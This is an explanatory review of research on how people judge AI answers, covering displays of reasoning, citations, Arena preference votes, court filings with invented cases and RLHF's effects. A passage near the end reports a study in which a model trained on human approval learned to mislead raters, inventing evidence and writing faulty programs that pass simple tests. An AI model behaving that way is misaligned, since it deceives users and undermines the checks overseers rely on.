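Faithfulness matters less to a reader who can follow the argument. A valid derivation shows that an answer is right even if the model guessed the answer and derived it afterwards. The risk of being misled is greater for a novice who cannot follow the derivation but takes it as a sign that the model worked carefully.

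### Five displays for the same hard problems

Palod and colleagues tested five common displays and randomly assigned 25 high-school graduates to each. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

The answers came from the model DeepSeek R1. One group saw only the answer, another also saw R1's raw reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace instead. The remaining two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. One group's explanations argued only that the answer was right, and the other's gave arguments for and against it.

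The paper reports precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted (H). Because half the answers were right, the share of wrong answers that people accepted (F) follows from these two figures:

F = H × (1 − precision) / precision

For the raw trace, this gives 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579, or about 0.55.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Correct judgments |
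|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures support part of this conclusion. People shown a trace or a one-sided explanation accepted more answers overall, including more than half of the wrong ones. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points, while the arguments for and against lowered it by about 6.

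But the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, with people accepting 54.0% of wrong answers with the trace and 54.2% without it. On either set of figures, the trace informed people at least as much as the arguments for and against did. Even the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

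The trace and the arguments for and against also led to the same share of correct judgments, but people who saw the trace accepted more answers, both right and wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and these acceptance rates stayed the same, about 73% of judgments would be correct with the trace and 66% with the arguments. The arguments would be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

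Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% with the answer alone, 41.9% with the trace and 43.9% with the one-sided explanation. They say that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but by these figures it was lower with both. They suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell whether it was right. That is probably true, but it means that the explanations gave people useful information.

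The experiment is too small to rank the displays. Each group made about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so a gap of up to about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The trace's effect on acceptance of right answers is barely larger than that, and the arguments' effect on wrong answers is much smaller. No display clearly led to more correct judgments than the answer alone.

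This experiment comes closest to testing length when it compares the full trace with its summary. The researchers asked for summaries of under 250 words, and the raw trace they print as an example is much longer than its summary. People accepted more right answers with the full trace than with the summary, but only slightly more wrong ones. If length had simply impressed them, acceptance of both should have risen by similar amounts. However, these differences could be due to chance, and shortening a trace removes reasoning as well as words.

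### Feeling that an explanation helped

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the raw traces. Yet a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after being given R1's answer and told to explain why it was correct, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached it.

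*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated summaries and explanations written afterward as easier to understand than R1's raw traces. An interface designer who relied on these ratings would probably replace the trace with a tidier account, whether or not it helped people judge the answer.

The results that Palod and colleagues report for helpful and unhelpful explanations make it possible to work out acceptance rates for each.

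| Display and rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace, helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Raw trace, not helpful | 53% | 22% |
| For and against, helpful | 73% | 45% |
| For and against, not helpful | 52% | 50% |

People accepted nearly every answer when they found the trace helpful, and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found it unhelpful. Traces may therefore have informed people partly by failing to convince them, for instance when the reasoning looked confused. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so someone who had already rejected an answer may have called the trace unhelpful for that reason.

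### How much people knew about each problem

Palod and colleagues also split the results by whether participants thought they could solve the problem. The table shows the share of correct judgments.

| Display | Knew the answer at once | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Raw trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
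| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

The arguments for and against did best among people who thought they might solve the problem. Among those who could not solve it, the raw trace did slightly better and also led to less false trust (43.9% compared with 45.9%). The results therefore do not show that people who depend entirely on the AI benefit most from seeing both sides.

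People who knew the answer judged least accurately when they saw arguments for and against, perhaps because the objections made them doubt a sound judgment. But their accuracy of 61.5% could represent as few as 8 correct judgments out of 13, so the result may well be due to chance.

An example in the paper suggests why some knowledge might be necessary. The AI correctly evaluates an integral. The case against its answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a quantity, but doesn't identify any in the solution. Readers who know some calculus could check whether the solution avoids these mistakes, but others would learn only that such mistakes are possible.

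Hearing both sides of a debate can still help people correct their judgments, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### More confidence, with and without more accuracy

An explanation can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version. Also seeing the model's explanation raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700.

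Hong and Roth describe cases where an explanation led participants to change a correct prediction of a model's answer to a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Predicting a model's answer is different from judging whether it is right, but the results suggest that people can overestimate how much an explanation has taught them about a model.

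*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a similar result for visual puzzles, in which 27 students chose the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer at each stage. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation. Confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. These averages combine written explanations with heat maps, so the text may not have caused the rise in confidence.

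In the same paper, the result was very different when 80 other students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was right on six of the ten questions. The table shows how often the students agreed with its right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with correct ones.

| Support | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
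|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations clearly informed these students, who agreed with more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy improved by a large and statistically significant amount, but people still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The paper gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrections, so one of them is probably a copying error.

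One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to answer it. A reader can compare each claim in the explanation with the passage, whereas with the visual puzzles they must match words to shapes. But a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the explanations for the puzzles, so the LSAT explanations may have been better.

### Layouts that people prefer

The layout of displayed reasoning may also affect whether people can check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for errors in GPT-5's reasoning, shown in six layouts. Some of the reasoning contained one planted error.

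The most popular layout, which 26% of participants preferred, set out a plan and then carried it out. People who saw this layout found the planted error 57.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for plain step-by-step text. They also more often reported errors when the reasoning was sound (19.2% compared with 7.7%).

Judging by the percentages, people probably assessed only about 20 flawed and 26 sound examples in each of these two layouts. The difference in finding errors is still too large to attribute to chance, but the difference in false alarms comes to about three people. The planned version may also have differed in length and wording, because each layout required its own prompt. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a layout by asking people which they like best.

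### Sources and visible contradictions

Besides bare and explained answers, Kim and colleagues tested answers with three clickable sources, either alone or together with an explanation.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
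| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because most people get these questions wrong. Explanations raised acceptance more for right answers than for wrong ones, but the researchers report no significant difference between the two increases, so there is no firm evidence that the explanations informed people. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, and this difference was significant. With both, people accepted more wrong answers than with sources alone.

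Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, people said they would ask one in 65.3% of responses if there was no explanation, compared with 27.6% if there was one. In real use, explanations may do some of their harm by discouraging people from asking for more information.

The benefit of sources seems to come partly from reading them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. However, people chose whether to click, and careful people may have been more likely to click. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source.

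The sources in this experiment were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues checked that they were real and relevant, and found that they tended to be accurate. The researchers warn that poor sources could make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested that possibility by attaching irrelevant citations to some answers. In the study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each answer. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five, either relevant to the answer or taken at random from other people's questions.

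Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and hovering over the number to see the web address counted as checking. So most of the effect came from the presence of citations.

People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but Ding and colleagues cannot tell whether checking lowered their trust or distrust led them to check. They measured trust with a rating and did not score whether the answers were right, so the experiment shows that a meaningless citation can raise people's trust ratings, but not that it makes them accept more wrong answers.

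Contradictions are another visible sign that an answer may be wrong. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations did so, and each went with a particular question, so people might have done better on those three questions anyway.

### Evidence for each claim

A citation at the end of an answer leaves readers to work out which claims it supports. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches them with evidence from research papers. It also shows which claims have no support and which of the papers' claims the answer left out.

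They tested it on 26 NASA researchers and engineers, who used a chatbot to help edit AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. Each person completed one task with the new interface and one with ordinary citations.

| Average result | Ordinary citations | Claim-by-claim evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of draft left unchanged | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
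| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The claim-by-claim evidence significantly lowered participants' trust, and they found the new interface significantly less usable, but they kept about as much of the AI's draft as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust alone does not change how much people rely on AI when time is short and the task is demanding.

The measure of reliance was crude, however. It counted the words people changed, excluding minor ones such as "the", so rewording a sound paragraph would affect it far more than correcting one crucial figure. The researchers did not count how many of the draft's errors people corrected, so the evidence could have helped people fix important mistakes without changing the score much.

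The evidence also appeared with the chatbot's answers rather than in the draft people were editing. To use it, they had to ask the chatbot about a point in the draft, inspect the claims in its reply and then return to the draft. An interface that marked unsupported claims in the draft might have changed their behaviour more.

### What the remedies require of the reader

Some of these remedies require very little knowledge. Anyone who reads carefully can notice a contradiction like the one in the explanation about the lungs and the skin. Sources can also help novices when they state the answer plainly, as they could for the factual questions that Kim and colleagues used. But a source on a disputed diagnosis might be a technical paper that only a specialist could interpret.

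Arguments for and against are harder to use because readers have to decide which side is stronger. Claim-by-claim evidence can be just as hard to use if readers must judge whether a passage supports a claim. It is easier if the interface makes that judgment for them, as the panel beside the fabricated summaries did, but novices could not have known if the panel had been wrong.

When an answer's wording matches the model's own confidence, readers can benefit without checking anything, but only as far as that confidence matches the model's accuracy. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer helps little if someone has no idea what the answer might be.

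Experts can use more of these remedies but may not make the effort. The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw short answers. The NASA researchers knew how to assess evidence, but the experiment excluded people who knew the papers well and gave participants only about 20 minutes for each task.

An experiment could test whether people are unable or unwilling to check AI answers. Novices and domain experts would see right and wrong answers with relevant, random or no citations. Some participants would have to open any citations before responding, while others could choose. If experts improved only when they had to open the citations, effort would be their main obstacle. If novices did no better even after reading relevant sources, they would need sources they could understand or someone else to check the answers for them.

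## Votes, conversations and court filings from real use

Participants in an experiment know that the researchers want them to judge the AI's answers. On Arena, a public website once called Chatbot Arena, visitors ask their own questions. Two AI models answer each one, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer before learning the models' names. Arena ranks the models by these votes.

A vote records which answer someone preferred, which may have little to do with whether that answer is right. Nobody supplies a correct answer for comparison, and some requests, such as one for a birthday poem, don't have one. The votes therefore cannot measure over-reliance, but they can show whether people prefer long or heavily formatted answers when they ask their own questions.

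### Separating style from quality

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and predicts how often model A will beat model B:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers approach 100%. If voters like long answers, a model can gain strength just by writing more. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators corrected for this by adding a term for each feature of style:

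P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature in people's votes. For length, the difference is:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

An answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) scores 0.33 against one of 20, while an answer of 520 scores only 0.02 against one of 500, though both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then standardizes these scores.

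A regression estimates the strengths and weights together. It can separate them because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the regression attributes those wins to length rather than to the model.

In LMSYS's regression, length had a weight of 0.249, and lists, headings and bold type had weights of 0.019 to 0.031. If the units are standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's would win about 56% of the time. Without length in the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. When LMSYS corrected for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

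LMSYS acknowledges that these are only correlations. If longer answers tend to contain more useful content, the regression attributes some of the benefit of that content to length, and the corrected ranking penalises useful thoroughness. The correction also covered only length and formatting, so a model that won votes by sounding confident would have kept that advantage.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena stopped using style control by default for its search ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 it began correcting for two more biases it had found in votes from ordinary chats. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

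Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives more recent figures on length. Scale AI sometimes asks users of its chat application to compare two replies in the middle of a conversation. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. After corrections for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th in the ranking and Claude Opus 4 rose from 6th to 3rd.

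People also favoured replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests people may have taken the wait as a sign of careful work.

More than half of Scale AI's users had an advanced or professional degree, so a good general education evidently does not remove the preference for long replies. But a reply that is 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer would usually contain more information, so these users may have had good reason to prefer it.

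### Citations and the votes of researchers

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes on answers from models that could search the web. People preferred longer answers and answers with more citations. In about 800 conversations, they had an AI model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning the vote almost as strongly as supporting ones, which fits the experimental finding that even random citations raise trust.

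For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific literature and collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers. Each of the first 102 voters had written at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The table compares the weights from the two sites.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
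| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 |

The researchers seem to have cared much more about whether a citation supported the claim. However, the SciArena figure for irrelevant citations also includes citations that contradicted the claim. Search Arena counted contradicting citations separately and found no significant effect.

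The researchers' lower weight for length is harder to interpret, because a difference of this size between the two sites does not have to come from expertise. Zhao and colleagues removed formatting from the answers and gave both models the same passages from the literature, so the answers probably differed less than those on Search Arena. The weight for length also varies with the type of question. When Search Arena users asked for a simple fact, it was only 0.156, almost as low as the researchers'.

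Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. After they adjusted for several features of the citations and for how much content was unique to each answer, length had no significant effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival was an estimated 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, a difference that was not statistically significant.

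They found the opposite in ResearchQA, a smaller collection in which 31 PhD-level annotators compared 169 pairs of answers. There, an answer one standard deviation longer was 21.4 points more likely to win. But every pair came from the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis did not adjust for which model wrote which answer. If one model's answers were usually both longer and better, the measured effect of length would include the effect of quality.

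It is still unclear whether expert voters care less about length. Arena's "Expert" ranking, introduced in November 2025, does not help because it selects the most demanding 5.5% of questions rather than the most knowledgeable voters. A fairer test would have researchers and laypeople vote on the same pairs of answers.

### Questioning the AI in ordinary conversations

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask for evidence, disagree, look it up elsewhere or leave. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, November 2026) examined 489,283 replies that people wrote to AI answers in 98,007 conversations, the latest from October 2025. Some users had shared their conversations publicly, and others had agreed to let researchers collect their chats with ChatGPT.

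An AI model sorted the replies into checking ("Are you sure?"), challenging (a correction such as "The notice says Monday") and accepting (carrying on without either). About three quarters of the replies followed a claim or recommendation that someone could check. In 28.7% of these 368,644 replies, the user checked or challenged the answer.

Answers often mentioned evidence without providing it. A phrase search found appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because about a third of the matches in a small sample were mistaken. The second may be too low, because the saved records do not always include links that users saw.

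Biswas and Lin then looked at which answers people questioned. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. When it suggested that the user verify something, both ratios were more than 20% higher. When it included a web address, the ratios were 73% and 86% higher, respectively.

Records of real conversations can't show that links make people suspicious. An AI may provide more links when the subject is controversial or the user has already asked for proof, and those users would question the answer anyway. Kim and colleagues could rule this out because they assigned explanations and sources at random.

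The features of an answer were poor predictors of how people responded. A statistical model using only these features predicted the type of reply with an area under the curve of 0.551, where 0.5 is chance. Information about the subject, purpose and stage of the conversation gave 0.592. Users were also far more sceptical in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, they questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers.

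Biswas and Lin included the length of answers only to adjust for it, so they did not test whether people question long answers less.

Such records also reveal little about what people believe. Suppose a chatbot says that a medicine is safe with alcohol, and the user then asks whether they can drive. The user may believe the answer, may have looked it up elsewhere, or may have decided to ask a pharmacist, but all of these count as accepting it. Someone who reads the answer and closes the window does not appear in the data, whether they were convinced or gave up in disbelief.

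The records also do not show whether the answers were right. A rate of 28.7% could be too low if many answers were wrong, or needlessly high if nearly all were right. The records do not show who the users were either, so a doctor who accepts a medical answer looks the same as a patient who does.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings can reveal that someone relied on a wrong answer, because an opponent or a judge may check what the AI wrote. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, lists ten invented cases in that brief.

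The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the company Vaquill. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

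Most of these cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), but many involve professionals. Of the 50 latest decisions Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 28 concerned people without a lawyer and 18 concerned lawyers. The others included a case in which a court annulled a Quebec arbitrator's award for relying on authorities that did not exist, and a Georgia case involving both a prosecutor and a judge.

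Lawyers know how to look up a case, so they could have discovered that the cited cases did not exist. The filings are good evidence that people who can check an AI's text do not always do so, but weaker evidence about why. An AI can easily imitate the fixed format of a legal citation, with its names, numbers, court and year, and the result looks just like a real one. But a lawyer short of time might have filed even clumsy text without checking it. Some lawyers had used products from legal publishers, whose reputation may have reassured them more than the writing did.

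We also can't work out from the number of cases how often lawyers file invented citations. We would need to know how many filings they prepare with AI, including those where they found and removed the mistakes, and how many invented citations nobody noticed. With few exceptions, Charlotin includes only cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

The increase since 2025 could therefore mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more people use AI, or that judges have become better at spotting fabrications. Use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of trainee lawyers on summer placements said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings come from lawyers and how many from people without one, so the larger number of cases in which the filer had no lawyer does not show that lawyers check more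 carefully.

### How approval shapes the text

People's preferences affect how AI models write as well as how they rank. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a *reward model* to predict which answer the raters will choose. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

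Reward models typically use the same formula as Arena's original ranking, with a score r for each answer in place of a strength for each AI model:

P(rater prefers A) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The formula has no separate term for style. If raters tend to choose the longer of two equally good answers, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the chatbot can raise its score by writing more. Raters may also prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one when they cannot tell that the confident answer is wrong, and training will then reward confidence whether or not it is justified.

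*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that much of the improvement in reward during training came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the benefit of the usual training.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge answers that a model produced before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model became no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming problems. Besides learning to sound convincing, the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence in some answers and to write some faulty programs that passed the simple tests people wrote for them.

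This kind of training can also make length a less useful cue. Once nearly every answer is long, length no longer helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but those who learned to trust long answers may continue to do so.

AI companies can optimise for public votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies privately tested models on Arena and published only selected scores. It also argues that unequal access to Arena's data allowed models to fit its voters' preferences too closely. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to optimise for human preference (Willison, 2025). Arena added the publicly available version to the site and changed its policies.

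Miroyan and colleagues suggest that developers could use Search Arena's votes to train reward models, perhaps together with objective measures. The objective measures would be important because a reward model trained only on the votes would probably score an answer higher for having more citations, even irrelevant ones.

Developers also use AI models as judges in place of human raters because the models are cheaper. Hou and colleagues gave the ResearchQA pairs to four such judges. For three of them, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival was 6 to 11 percentage points more likely to win. Telling the judges not to favour length changed at most 3% of their choices. The fourth judge, Skywork, was the only one trained specifically as a reward model, and it showed no significant preference for length, so the preference does not seem inevitable.

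### How often current models guess

Training on approval could also encourage models to guess when they do not know the answer. A rater who cannot check the answer may approve of a plausible guess but is unlikely to approve of "I don't know".

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess on a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the company calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, and calls this the "hallucination rate". The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), and the others come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026).

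| Model | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Leading models therefore differ greatly in how often they guess. Developers can evidently build a capable model that usually declines to answer instead of guessing, but these figures do not show which parts of training cause the difference.

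A model that guesses less often can still give less reliable answers. Suppose one model knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest. It gives about 6 wrong answers, which is 6% of its answers. Another model knows only 50 and guesses on 11% of the rest. It also gives about 6 wrong answers, but they make up 10% of its answers.

The guessing rate also does not measure tone, because a wrong answer counts as a guess whether the model states it flatly or says it is unsure. To measure tone, a tester would have to record how sure each answer sounds and compare the right answers with the wrong ones.
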